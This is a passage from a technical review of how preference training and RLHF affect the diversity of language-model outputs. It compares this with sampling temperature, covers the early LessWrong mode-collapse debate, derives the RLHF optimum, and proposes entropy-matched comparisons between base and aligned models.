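In a third experiment, Mohammadi calculated the entropy of the five most likely tokens at each step of a short story about a company founder. The base model averaged 1.48 bits and the chat model 0.96. The maximum, for five equally likely tokens, is 2.32. The calculation ignores every token below the top five, so it probably understates the gap if the base model gives those tokens more probability than the chat model does.

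Mohammadi chose T = 1 "for maximum response variation" and defines temperature as a number no greater than 1. Samplers accept higher values, so these results show a large difference at one setting, not the most variety that the chat model could produce. The experiment did not test whether the customers would still be 32-year-old women at T = 1.5, or whether their reviews would still make sense.

A more varied model isn't necessarily better liked. West and Potts had annotators compare four-line poems by the 70B base model and two aligned models on four everyday topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant, and it won on overall preference on only one topic. The test was small, with five poems per model on each topic, but it suggests that a measure of variety alone would have missed most of what the annotators cared about.

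### Results at a second temperature

Janiak and colleagues make it possible to see the same pair of models at two shared temperatures. They followed Kirk and colleagues in using a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and sampling 16 answers to each prompt. From one supervised fine-tuned model they trained four others:

- PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm of classic RLHF.
- DPO, short for direct preference optimisation.
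- ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
- KTO, which learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable.

These are the overall diversity scores on instructions similar to the training data.

| Training | T = 0.1 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.135 | 0.469 |
| PPO | 0.141 | 0.480 |
| DPO | 0.152 | 0.474 |
| ORPO | 0.148 | 0.485 |
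| KTO | 0.162 | 0.459 |

KTO is the most diverse of the five models at T = 0.1 and the least diverse at T = 1. A researcher who tested only one of these temperatures would therefore conclude that KTO increases or reduces diversity depending on which one they chose.

The reversal occurs because raising the temperature increases the fine-tuned baseline's diversity more than the KTO model's. At T = 0.1, the two tie on diversity of meaning at 0.069, and KTO leads on diversity of wording, 0.255 to 0.201. At T = 1, KTO still leads slightly on wording, 0.701 to 0.680, but the baseline leads on meaning, 0.258 to 0.216. Both models repeat themselves so much at the low temperature that their diversity of meaning can differ only slightly.

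(Janiak and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of three measures, including one for logic. For these KTO and baseline results, though, the printed totals equal the average of the wording and meaning scores alone. On the logic measure KTO changes sides too, from above the baseline at T = 0.1 to below it at T = 1.)

The reversal for KTO is weak evidence, because it rests on differences of 0.027 and 0.010 and the tables give no margins of error. The effect of temperature is clearer. Going from T = 0.1 to T = 1 raises every model's score by about 0.3 or more, while the largest difference between any two models at the same temperature is under 0.03. In this study, temperature had more than ten times the effect of training method.

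Janiak and colleagues report that every method except ORPO reduced diversity of meaning at T = 1, in agreement with Kirk and colleagues' earlier finding about RLHF. But in their detailed figures, PPO, the closest match to the method Kirk and colleagues studied, scored slightly higher than the baseline on two of the four sets of prompts and lower on the other two. The preference training also included safety examples that the baseline had not seen, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

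Janiak and colleagues conclude that tuning the temperature can largely mitigate alignment's effect on diversity. This is fair advice for someone who wants more varied answers from an aligned model. Raising the temperature did little harm to factual accuracy and mainly reduced conciseness. On a set of harder instructions, KTO's conciseness score fell by 6.1 percentage points. But the baseline also became more varied at the higher temperature, and the gap between it and KTO in diversity of meaning was larger there. Raising an aligned model's diversity score therefore does not show that it has kept everything the earlier model had.

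Murthy and colleagues raised the temperature further, to T = 1.5 and T = 2, and defined diversity differently. They asked whether a model could stand in for a population of people who hold different concepts. In one task, 150 simulated people each named the colour they associated with a word, twice. If people differ, one person's two answers should resemble each other more than answers from two different people do. The diversity score is based on the difference between the variation within each person's answers and the variation between people, and real participants scored 15.82. In a second task, models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and the researchers estimated the chance that the population held more than one concept.

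No model reached the human score on the colour task. Preference-trained models scored about the same as their counterparts or lower on that task, except in the Gemma pair when the temperature varied, so the conclusion for that pair depended on how the temperature was set. A regression put the average effect of preference training at −0.495 points. Preference-trained models generally scored lower on the similarity task too, except in the Gemma pair and at some temperature settings.

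Raising the temperature also did little to increase these scores. On the colour task, its estimated effect was 0.093, compared with 0.294 for changing the prompt, and even unrelated or scrambled text at the start of the prompt helped. On the similarity task, the effect of temperature was slightly negative. This makes sense because, without a persona in the prompt, all 150 "people" are draws from the same distribution. A higher temperature makes them differ more from one another, but it also makes each one less consistent, so it adds noise without creating the distinct individuals the score is meant to capture. The researchers also had to discard some of the highest temperature settings because they produced too many invalid replies.

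### An early dispute about mode collapse

Much of this argument first appeared on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. A widely read 2022 post there described what it called mode collapse, in which a model converges on a few outputs where many would be reasonable. In one example, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept choosing 97 when asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100. In another, it kept steering a comic story about a lawyer hired to represent a chatbot towards the same ending, in which the narrator walks out.

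The post attributed this to RLHF. It later emerged that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, without reinforcement learning, but people continued to associate RLHF with mode collapse.

Early in 2023, a second group of researchers posted a replication attempt. They compared three OpenAI models: code-davinci-002 (the base model), text-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 (trained with RLHF). The RLHF model did not settle on 97. Across four prompts asking for a random number, two of them formatted as code, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. The base model had the lowest entropy on one further prompt, although the researchers called this result weaker than they had hoped because text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer with a number in the range.

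They also tried the story about the lawyer on davinci, an older base model, at T = 0.3. Of the ten completions they listed, six ended with someone leaving, as the fine-tuned model's had, and three others kept repeating the same few lines. So a supposed symptom of alignment appeared at a low temperature in a model with no alignment training. Mohammadi later reported that the chat version of Llama 2 kept returning to a few stock descriptions of Grace Hopper even after a change to its opening sentence, and that the base model did nothing similar at low temperatures. But the experiments Mohammadi measured all ran at T = 1, so they don't settle the disagreement.

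Some readers objected that the replication's first version used davinci for the main comparison, even though OpenAI had not made the other two models from it. The researchers reran their tests with code-davinci-002 and said their observations did not change much.

A more fundamental objection was that next-token entropy is the wrong thing to measure. Commenters recalled an OpenAI model that was over-trained to produce positive sentiment and ended every story with a wedding party. Such a model's token entropy could look normal even though its stories were all alike. The person who raised this point suggested comparing the meanings of whole outputs instead. One of the researchers replied that they had tried this, but that the available tool placed similar completions far apart.

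*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later drew the same distinction using models trained for the purpose, without having to guess what OpenAI had done. The same commenter also argued from experience that anyone who generated more than a few poems with the newer models noticed that they kept producing rhyming, cheerful verse even when told not to.

The researchers had a theoretical reason to expect less collapse from RLHF than from plain fine-tuning. The RLHF penalty keeps the model's probabilities close to those of the starting model, and two distributions that are close in this sense must also have similar entropies. They conceded that this bound on the entropy difference might be too loose to matter in practice. After OpenAI published its GPT-4 report, which showed that post-training had damaged the model's calibration, they added that RLHF models do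 have lower entropy in some settings. They still claimed that the phenomenon was less clear-cut than most people on the forum believed. That was reasonable given four prompts and three models, but the consistent losses that Ansari found across 15 pairs make the claim harder to defend for random numbers today.

Other comments on the original post questioned whether low entropy was a fault. If a model assigns a claim 80% probability, a user who asks about it wants to hear "probably" every time. Sampling from that distribution at T = 1 would produce "yes" about four times in five and "no" the rest of the time, which few users would want. People usually lower a base model's temperature to get sensible answers, and on this view fine-tuning builds the same preference into the model.

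The commenter who made this argument thought that much of fine-tuning consisted of learning to stick to the answer the base model would give at a temperature of zero. He suggested that multiplying all the scores by a constant would have much the same effect on other prompts. If the constant is greater than one, this is mathematically identical to lowering the temperature. If that were all post-training did, the base model at some lower temperature would give the same distribution as the aligned model in every context. But he added that fine-tuning must do something slightly more sophisticated, because fine-tuned models avoid some of the faults that base models show at zero temperature.

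## Whether an aligned model is a base model at a lower temperature

If fine-tuning only multiplied a base model's scores by a constant, the diversity gap at equal settings would be a difference of scale. This idea has an exact form. Write p₀(i) for the base model's probability for token i and p₁(i) for the aligned model's. The hypothesis is that a single number k, greater than 1, satisfies

p₁(i) ∝ p₀(i)^k

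in every context. Sampling the aligned model at temperature kT then raises p₀ to the power k/(kT), which is 1/T. Sampling the base model at temperature T does the same, so the two models would produce the same texts with the same probabilities.

If k = 2 and a base model gives three words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, squaring and rescaling them gives the aligned model's probabilities of 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. At T = 1, the base model has 2.80 effective choices and the aligned model has 2.35. But sampling the aligned model at T = 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results, which restores the base model's 50%, 30% and 20%.

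If an aligned model is a base model at a lower temperature, it must rank tokens in the same order as the base model, and the log-odds between any two tokens must be k times the base model's, with the same k in every context. The evidence is mixed. A single temperature largely repaired the calibration of Anthropic's early RLHF models, as the hypothesis would suggest. But when prompted for a random number, Qwen3-1.7B most often gave 17 before post-training and 15 after it, which contradicts the predicted order unless the different prompt formats caused the change.

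### The optimum of preference training

Theory also gives reasons for doubt. For a prompt x, classic RLHF tries to turn a starting model π₀ into the model π that maximises average reward minus a penalty:

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here y is a whole answer drawn from π, r is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers from π. To find the best π, define

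π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). When one puts that into the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

β log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. DPO has the same optimum.

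For π* to be a power of π₀, the factor exp(r/β) must itself be proportional to a power of π₀. Taking logarithms, the reward must have the form

r(x,y) = β(k − 1)·log π₀(y|x) + c(x)

For the aligned model to be the starting model at a lower temperature, the reward must be linear in the starting model's log-probability, with the same slope for every prompt. Two answers to the same prompt would then get the same reward whenever the starting model assigns them equal probability, even if one was helpful and the other was rubbish, so the reward could not reflect a human preference between them.

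With any other reward, no single temperature turns π* back into π₀, and the order of the answers by probability often changes too. An answer overtakes a likelier one when its advantage in reward exceeds β times the log of the odds against it under π₀. At common values of β, a small advantage is enough. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1. The standard reward model sets the difference in reward between two answers to the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If two thirds of raters prefer an answer, the odds are 2 to 1, and training at β = 0.1 multiplies that answer's probability relative to the other's by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The preferred answer therefore overtakes an alternative that was a thousand times likelier under the starting model.

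This derivation describes the end point of ideal training, and real training may stop well short of it. The starting model has usually also been through supervised fine-tuning, so the formula leaves out how that stage changed the base model.

### Sharpening texts and sharpening tokens

In the formula for π*, y is a whole answer, but a sampler applies temperature to one token at a time. Suppose a model starts a text with A or B, each with probability 0.5. Ten equally likely continuations can follow A, and only one can follow B. Each of the ten texts that start with A has probability 0.05, and the text that starts with B has probability 0.5.

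Sharpening whole texts at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities. The A texts get 0.0025 each, or 0.025 together, and the B text gets 0.25. After rescaling, B has a probability of 0.91. Sharpening each token at the same temperature leaves B at 0.5, because A and B were equally likely. The ten continuations also stay equally likely, so the ordinary temperature setting has no effect on this model.

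This matters even if post-training only sharpens the distribution. If it squared the probabilities of whole texts, the aligned model would start with B ten times as often as with A. Sampling at T = 2 would then reduce those odds to the square root of 10, about 3.2 to one. B would still come first 76% of the time, and no finite temperature would restore the even split.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two operations differ in general. The weight of a first token under whole-text sharpening is a sum of powers, one for each text that could follow. Under token-level sharpening it is a power of the sum. They give an example in which the methods disagree about which token is best. The text "ab" has a weight of 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" has none. Squaring whole texts favours starting with a, by 0.160 to 0.125, while squaring the first token's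 probability favours b, by 0.250 to 0.160. (The weights add up to 0.90, but rescaling them would not change the comparison.)

An earlier paper, *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023), called the token-level version a "myopic approximation" to the whole-text one. Cao and colleagues derive that, to first order, sharpening whole texts is the same as sharpening each token and also penalising tokens that lead to uncertain continuations, in proportion to the entropy of the rest of the text. In the example with A and B, that entropy is log 10 after A and zero after B, which accounts for all of B's tenfold advantage.

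A model sharpened in this way would favour openings that make the rest of the text predictable. This is consistent with the nudging experiment, in which a few words from an aligned model led a base model to produce text with a low branching factor. The experiment is only suggestive evidence of sharpening, since a reward for stock openings would have the same effect.

### Splitting the KL penalty

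Slocum and colleagues trace the loss of diversity to the KL penalty itself, which does two jobs:

KL(π‖π₀) = H(π, π₀) − H(π)

The cross-entropy H(π, π₀) is the average surprise of the starting model at the new model's answers, so penalising it keeps the answers plausible. Subtracting the entropy H(π) rewards variety. Ordinary training gives both terms the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight, α, in a method they call Soft Preference Learning. The optimum becomes

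π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(β/α)·exp(r(x,y)/α)

which is the ordinary optimum π* raised to the power β/α. (Their appendix makes a sign error in the cross-entropy term on the way to this result, but the result is correct.) The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on whole texts.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the starting model finds equally likely. With α = β = 0.1, the aligned model favors the preferred answer by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Doubling α to 0.2 lowers the odds to 4⁵, or 1,024 to one. At α = 1 the odds are 4 to 1, matching the split among raters.

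Raising α alone weakens the influence of π₀ along with that of the reward, so it still does not lead back to the starting model. In the limit, every possible text becomes equally likely. To recover π₀, one would have to raise α and β together, so that only the reward loses influence. Even a perfect whole-text temperature, applied to an aligned model after training, would flatten what the model learned in pretraining as well as what post-training added.

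To compare their method with ordinary temperature, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences between assistant replies. They sampled a DPO model at temperatures from 1 to 1.5, beyond which its replies were nearly always incoherent. Using their method, they trained separate models with α/β between 1 and 11. Each model answered 500 prompts 16 times. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity, and their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine plots. When they also allowed DPO to use top-p, top-k or min-p, their method gave a better trade-off on six.

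One prompt asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. At T = 1 the DPO model often gave the doctor the same name. At T = 1.4 the stories varied more but contained many strings that were not words. A model trained with α/β = 2 also produced varied stories, with much less damage to the language.

The new method had a smaller advantage in mathematics, where the researchers drew 128 solutions to each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them was right. DPO at T = 1 did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the new method beat DPO at T = 1 by 10% and DPO at a higher temperature by 4%.

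These experiments compare ways of making a preference-trained model more varied, but they don't measure how close any of the models came to the base model. They do show that much of the damage from a high temperature comes from applying it token by token. Avoiding that damage requires a new training run for each value of α, whereas a user can change the sampler's temperature without retraining.

### Can sharpening alone explain the gains?

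Another way to test the hypothesis is to sharpen a base model and compare it with a model trained with reinforcement learning. Karan and Du did this by sharpening the base model's distribution over whole texts. Rescaling the probabilities directly would require an infeasible sum over every possible text, so they used a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It picks a random position in a draft, rewrites everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version based partly on how its probability, raised to a power, compares with the old one's. Repeated enough times, this process samples from the sharpened distribution.

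On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the method nearly matched GRPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning. It beat GRPO on HumanEval, which tests programming, a subject the GRPO model was not trained on. Karan and Du also report that their samples stayed diverse and were much more likely than GRPO's to include at least one correct answer in several attempts. Taken at face value, this counts against the hypothesis. If reinforcement learning were the same kind of sharpening, the two methods should lose similar amounts of diversity for similar gains in accuracy.

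The diversity that Karan and Du observed may partly reflect incomplete sharpening. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that power samplers do not reach the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Drawing several answers and picking one with a suitable score reproduced most of the samplers' gains. Fine-tuning base models to match the sharpened distribution directly came much closer to it, but the improvements were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks.

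Training a model to sharpen itself has also proved difficult. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on a task reward with training whose reward is the base model's log-probability. Without a KL penalty, the best policy under the second reward always gives the base model's most likely answer. This training was highly unstable in models with 3 billion parameters, although sharpening at sampling time could compete with training on the task reward. So the accuracy gains from reinforcement learning on a task reward are not in themselves evidence of a power law, and its objective is clearly different from that of sharpening.

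The strongest recent evidence for some kind of sharpening comes from tasks in which models use tools over several steps. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 pairs of base and post-trained models up to 128 attempts at each task. The table shows how the largest Gemma 4 pair (31 billion parameters) did on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base | Post-trained |
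|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Sharpening would produce this split. Raising the base model's probabilities to a power makes success more reliable on tasks where the model already leans towards a successful approach, and rarer where it leans towards a failing one. An accurate reward in the formula for π* would instead raise the odds of success on every task, so it could not increase the number of tasks that the model never solves.

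But these models' post-training covered many tasks and may have rewarded habits that fail in WebShop. Oh and colleagues also gave the base models a special system prompt and a more forgiving tool interface, while the post-trained models used each benchmark's default set-up. A task that was never solved isn't necessarily impossible for the model, since one with a success rate of 0.5% would go unsolved in 128 attempts slightly more than half the time. The results fit a loose version of the hypothesis, in which post-training strengthens what the base model already tends to do, but they can't establish that a single power k describes the change.

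### Entropy and log loss

Cao and colleagues plotted base versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 at T = 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 alongside the instruction-tuned versions. They used 5,000 examples from each of three sources: Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum, and solutions to programming contests. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human-written text, along with the writing prompt or programming problem if there was one, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. They measured the entropy per token of the model's continuations and its log loss per token on the human original.

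At T = 1, the base models' entropy was well above their log loss, and it rose as the text got longer. Cao and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors, in which one odd token puts the model in an unfamiliar context and makes another odd token more likely. Lowering the temperature reduced the entropy but raised the log loss, and instruction tuning generally did the same.

An example with two possible next words shows why entropy and log loss move in opposite directions when the temperature is lowered. Suppose people use one word 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the base model has learned exactly these probabilities. Its entropy and log loss are both 0.325 nats. At T = 0.8, the model gives the words probabilities of 94% and 6%. Its entropy falls to 0.228 nats, but its log loss rises to 0.337 because people still use the rarer word 10% of the time.

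Model size affected base and instruction-tuned models differently. Small and large base models needed similar temperatures to bring entropy into line with log loss. Instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss more in larger models, and the largest ended up with entropy that was too low. A fixed temperature correction would therefore suit some sizes better than others. However, Cao and colleagues warn that this pattern does not hold across model families, and they call for experiments with more controlled instruction tuning. In Llama 3, instruction tuning even seemed to increase the gap between entropy and log loss. They suspect that the family's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was misconfigured, and they hope to repeat the measurement.

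The shared direction does not show that instruction tuning is equivalent to lowering the temperature. If it were, each instruction-tuned model would lie on the curve that its base model traces as the temperature falls, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that it does. Even a model on that curve could differ from its base model at a lower temperature, since two quite different distributions can have the same average entropy and log loss. The task also favours base models, which developers train to continue documents, so some of the extra log loss after instruction tuning may come from training for a different task rather than from a loss of variety.

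In theory, a temperature applied to whole texts could lower a base model's entropy to its log loss without raising the log loss, but calculating it would mean summing over every possible text. Cao and colleagues prove that a token-by-token procedure can do the same if it has accurate predictions of the entropy of the remaining text. They describe the procedure as impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every step and every candidate token.

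### Why a higher temperature may not restore coverage

A user who raises an aligned model's temperature hopes to regain coverage, which log loss measures. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* uses precision and recall to explain why raising the temperature often fails to restore it. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible under a reference distribution, such as human writing. Recall is the share of the reference distribution that the model covers. A text counts as fully covered if the model gives it at least a small multiple, λ, of its reference probability, and partly covered if the model gives it less.

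The paper proves an upper limit on recall at temperature T:

recall ≤ (s/λ)·exp(ZL/T)

In this formula, s is the share of all possible texts of L tokens that are acceptable, and Z is the largest difference between any two scores. As T rises, the exponential falls towards 1 and the limit falls towards s/λ. Since almost all strings of tokens are nonsense, s is tiny. The paper estimates that about 0.03% of the vocabulary holds 90% of the probability at a typical step in a programming solution, compared with 3.9% for stories.

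The limit matters only at high temperatures, so the paper also works through a simplified model with two kinds of error. At one position in the text, the model gives some acceptable tokens too little probability, and a higher temperature helps. At another, it gives a little probability to unacceptable tokens, and a higher temperature makes this worse. In the paper's example, 80 of the 100 tokens in the vocabulary are unacceptable and together have 15% of the probability, which would rise to 46% at T = 2. Because the sampler uses the same temperature at both positions, raising it may increase recall at first, but recall falls once the loss at the second position outweighs the gain at the first.

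Experiments showed the same pattern. When a small model wrote multiplication problems, recall rose with temperature, peaked, and eventually fell to zero. For instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models on programming contests and models fine-tuned to write stories, recall improved little or not at all before declining.

For programming, the paper measures recall as the chance of solving a problem within 100 attempts minus the chance of solving it in one. A model that solved everything at the first attempt would score zero, so a low score can reflect reliability as well as poor coverage. The paper also doesn't compare these models with their base versions, so its results don't show how much coverage post-training removed.

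Its proposed remedy is to train for coverage and lower the temperature later if quality matters more. For stories generated by OLMo-1B at T = 1, one such training method raised recall from 8.9 to 12.6 and left precision almost unchanged, at 81.3 compared with 81.4. Another raised recall to 11.9 but cut precision to 54.2. The new methods were also sometimes less stable than ordinary training.

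## Matching entropy instead of temperature

In an entropy-matched comparison, researchers adjust each model's temperature separately until both models have the same effective entropy, then compare the outputs on another measure. If one model's outputs are still less varied, a difference in average randomness per token cannot be the reason.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have deliberately matched the entropy of a base model and its aligned version. The closest case happened by accident in Yang and Holtzman's tests of two Llama-3-70B models. At T = 0.6 and top-p 0.9, the two had almost equal branching factors and accuracy, but the base model's accuracy varied far more from draw to draw. Evidently, two models with nearly the same entropy per token can still behave differently.

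Nadeem and colleagues used the idea earlier, in 2020, to compare sampling algorithms. They found that at matched entropy, top-k, nucleus and temperature sampling offered similar trade-offs between quality and diversity. If two samplers run at different entropies, a difference in their output may reflect the settings rather than the algorithms, and the same reasoning applies to two models.

### The procedure

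1. Fix the prompts, the number of outputs per prompt, the maximum length and any truncation.
2. Choose a target entropy in nats per token.
3. Sample from the first model at a trial temperature. At every token it writes, compute the entropy of the distribution the sampler drew from, and average the results.
4. Adjust the temperature by bisection. Start with one temperature that gives too little entropy and one that gives too much, test the midpoint, and keep the half of the interval that contains the target. Repeat until the entropy is close enough.
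5. Do the same for the second model, unless its own entropy is the target.
6. Draw fresh outputs from both models at the final temperatures, and score their diversity with a measure other than entropy.

Seven rounds of bisection, starting with the range 0.5 to 1.5, narrow the temperature to within 0.01. Each round needs new samples because changing the temperature changes the text the model generates. The number of samples limits how closely the entropies can be matched. If average entropy varies between outputs with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, 400 independent outputs give a mean with a standard error of 0.01 nats.

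A version of step 3 that takes less computation averages the negative log probabilities of the tokens the model generated. It has to use the probabilities after temperature and truncation, because at any temperature other than 1 the learned probabilities would overestimate the entropy on average.

Bisection also assumes that entropy rises with temperature. This is always true in a single context but can fail over whole texts, so the entropy at every temperature tried is worth plotting.

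### Which model to move

The obvious target for matching is one model's entropy at T = 1. A researcher can either lower the base model's temperature to match the aligned model's entropy or raise the aligned model's temperature to match the base model's entropy, and these two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose each model picks a whole answer in one step, and the diversity score is the chance that two answers differ in meaning. The base model can give three wordings of one idea, with a probability of 20% each, and eight other ideas, with a probability of 5% each. The aligned model can give only two ideas, each with one common wording at 40% and ten rare wordings at 1% each.

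| Match | T, base | T, aligned | Effective choices, both | Chance of different meanings, base | Chance of different meanings, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the base model | 0.50 | 1 | 5.2 | 27% | 50% |
| Raise the aligned model | 1 | 1.27 | 8.7 | 62% | 50% |

Lowering the base model's temperature concentrates its answers on the three wordings of its most likely idea, and the other eight ideas nearly vanish. Raising the aligned model's temperature only adds rare wordings of the same two ideas. The aligned model therefore looks more diverse than the base model if we match entropy by lowering the base model's temperature, and less diverse if we match it by raising the aligned model's. The example is contrived, but a real pair of models could behave this way.

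Which model's temperature to change depends on the purpose of the comparison. Lowering the base model's temperature tests whether alignment did anything beyond ordinary sharpening, and it keeps the base model in the range where people tend to use it. Raising the aligned model's temperature tests whether a user could get the base model's variety back, but a usable match isn't always possible. Slocum and colleagues' DPO model was nearly always incoherent above T = 1.5, and some entropy targets can't be reached at any temperature. In the earlier example with 33 answers, lowering the base model to T ≈ 0.61 gave both models three effective choices, but no temperature could raise the aligned model to the base model's ten.

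A third option is to match both models' entropy to a target taken from human writing. Cao and colleagues point out that a model's log loss on a text is an upper limit on the text's entropy, and that more accurate models give a tighter limit. A researcher could therefore use the base model's log loss on human stories as the target for both models' stories. For the base models that Cao and colleagues tested, this would generally mean a temperature below 1. This method doesn't treat either model's default as the standard, but it requires human text of the right kind. Results at several entropies are more informative than results at one, whatever the target.

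### What counts as equal entropy

One choice in matching entropy is whether to match it per token or per text, which give different results when the models' outputs differ in length. Suppose the base model writes 100 tokens at 1 nat each, and the aligned model writes 250 tokens. Matching per token equalises how open each token choice is, but gives the aligned model a total of 250 nats against the base model's 100. Matching per text equalises the effective number of whole answers by giving both models 100 nats, which leaves the aligned model only 0.4 nats per token. Cutting all outputs to a common length removes the conflict but ignores how they end.

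The measured entropy also depends on how it is averaged. If one output has 10 tokens at 2 nats each and another has 90 tokens at 0.5, averaging over all 100 tokens gives 0.65 nats, but averaging the two outputs' own means gives 1.25. Yang and colleagues divide each output's total by its length before averaging, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. They then convert each prompt's entropy into a branching factor before averaging over prompts, which gives extra weight to open-ended prompts. For example, if two models both average 1 nat over two prompts, a model with 0 nats on one and 2 on the other has an average branching factor of 4.2, while a model with 1 nat on each has 2.7.

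As that pair also shows, a single temperature per model can match average entropy while the models still differ on every prompt. Choosing a separate temperature for each prompt would fix this, but it could also erase a difference that should count in the comparison. If alignment has made a model's answers about capital cities more predictable but left its stories varied, raising its temperature on the geography questions until its entropy matches the base model's would mostly add wrong capitals. Matching entropy within groups of similar prompts is a reasonable compromise, provided the researcher chooses the groups before seeing the scores.

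Entropy should be matched on the truncated distribution, because that is the one the sampler uses. In the 33-answer example, both models have 3.0 effective choices when the base model is at T ≈ 0.61. Adding top-p 0.9 then reduces the base model to 2.2 effective choices and leaves the aligned model at 3.0. A researcher who matched entropy on the full distribution but generated text with top-p would wrongly report that the models were matched.

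### The problem of circularity

Matching two models on entropy forces the difference in their entropy to zero, as well as the difference in their branching factor if that is computed with the same averaging. This is not evidence about alignment, because the procedure would give the same result for any two models that can reach the target entropy. An entropy-matched comparison can only test for differences that entropy doesn't determine, such as whether the outputs differ in meaning, name different things or solve a problem in different ways.

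Log loss can also still be used, even though it is computed from the model's probabilities, because it depends on text that people wrote. In the earlier example, people use one word 90% of the time and another 10%. A model that has learned these probabilities and a model that has them reversed both have an entropy of 0.325 nats, but their log losses are 0.325 and 2.08 nats. Cao and colleagues plotted the difference between entropy and log loss against log loss for base and instruction-tuned models. They did not compare log loss at matched entropy, but their data would allow it, because adding the two coordinates of any point gives its entropy.

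Other diversity scores fall in between. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) tested several of them in *I've Seen How This Goes*, using sets of outputs generated at known temperatures. Across three writing tasks, the rank correlation with temperature was 0.76 to 0.92 for the variety of word sequences and 0.65 to 0.80 for a score that compares sentence meanings through a neural network. The more closely a score follows temperature, the more of the gap between base and aligned models an entropy match is likely to remove before they are compared. Scores for meaning are therefore the better choice here, although they also vary with temperature.

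### Progressive conditional surprise

Khoriaty and colleagues' measure correlates with temperature more strongly than any other score on all three tasks (0.93, 0.92 and 0.78). They call this "mechanically unsurprising", because the measure is a kind of conditional entropy and temperature directly changes the entropy of the output. However, the measure also has a component that matching entropy would not determine.

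To compute it, they put several answers to one prompt in a row and give them to a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B. They record the surprise of each answer given the ones before it, in bits per byte of text. If the answers share a pattern, the scoring model can use the earlier ones to predict the later ones, and the surprise falls along the row. They average the results over random orders of the answers and take the value for the last position, written aₙ. This value equals an answer's surprise on its own minus the reduction from seeing the others.

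Random characters would remain highly surprising to the end, so Khoriaty and colleagues multiply aₙ by a coherence term, C = 2^(−h), where h is the average surprise per byte when the scoring model reads each answer alone. If h is 1 bit per byte, C is 0.5.

The score was tested on artificial sets of ten answers. One set consisted of paraphrases of the same content, and another mixed forms such as a recipe, a poem and computer code. Taken alone, the answers in the two sets were almost equally surprising, at 0.80 and 0.78 bits per byte. When an answer came last, after the other nine, its surprise was 0.16 for the paraphrases and 0.31 for the mixed forms. An entropy-matched comparison needs to detect this kind of difference, where individual texts are about equally unpredictable but one set is much more repetitive.

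The coherence term is less reliable. A set of answers with scrambled words scored 0.29, higher than the 0.19 for the coherent mixed forms, because the scoring model still detected a template in the scrambled text.

Khoriaty and colleagues then applied the score to four stages of OLMo-2-7B. They drew ten answers per prompt at T = 1 without truncation, using everyday instructions and prompts designed to invite varied answers. Because surprise per byte falls as an answer goes on, they cut all answers to a prompt to the same length. They dropped the 111 of 300 prompts for which this length was under 50 bytes.

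| Stage | Instructions (150 prompts) | Prompts inviting variety (39 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.281 | 0.303 |

The score falls at every stage on both sets. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of the total drop on the instructions and nearly two thirds on the other prompts. A study that starts from a fine-tuned model, like Kirk and colleagues', would miss most of the loss on this measure.

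However, this comparison uses equal temperatures, and the score tracks temperature closely. Sharper distributions alone should account for some of the fall, but the table doesn't show how much. The base model also received bare prompts, while the later stages received them in a chat format. A matched comparison would lower the base model's temperature until its entropy per token equalled that of the final stage, then recompute the score. Any remaining gap would be much better evidence that the aligned model's answers share more content or form.

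### Entropy along a text

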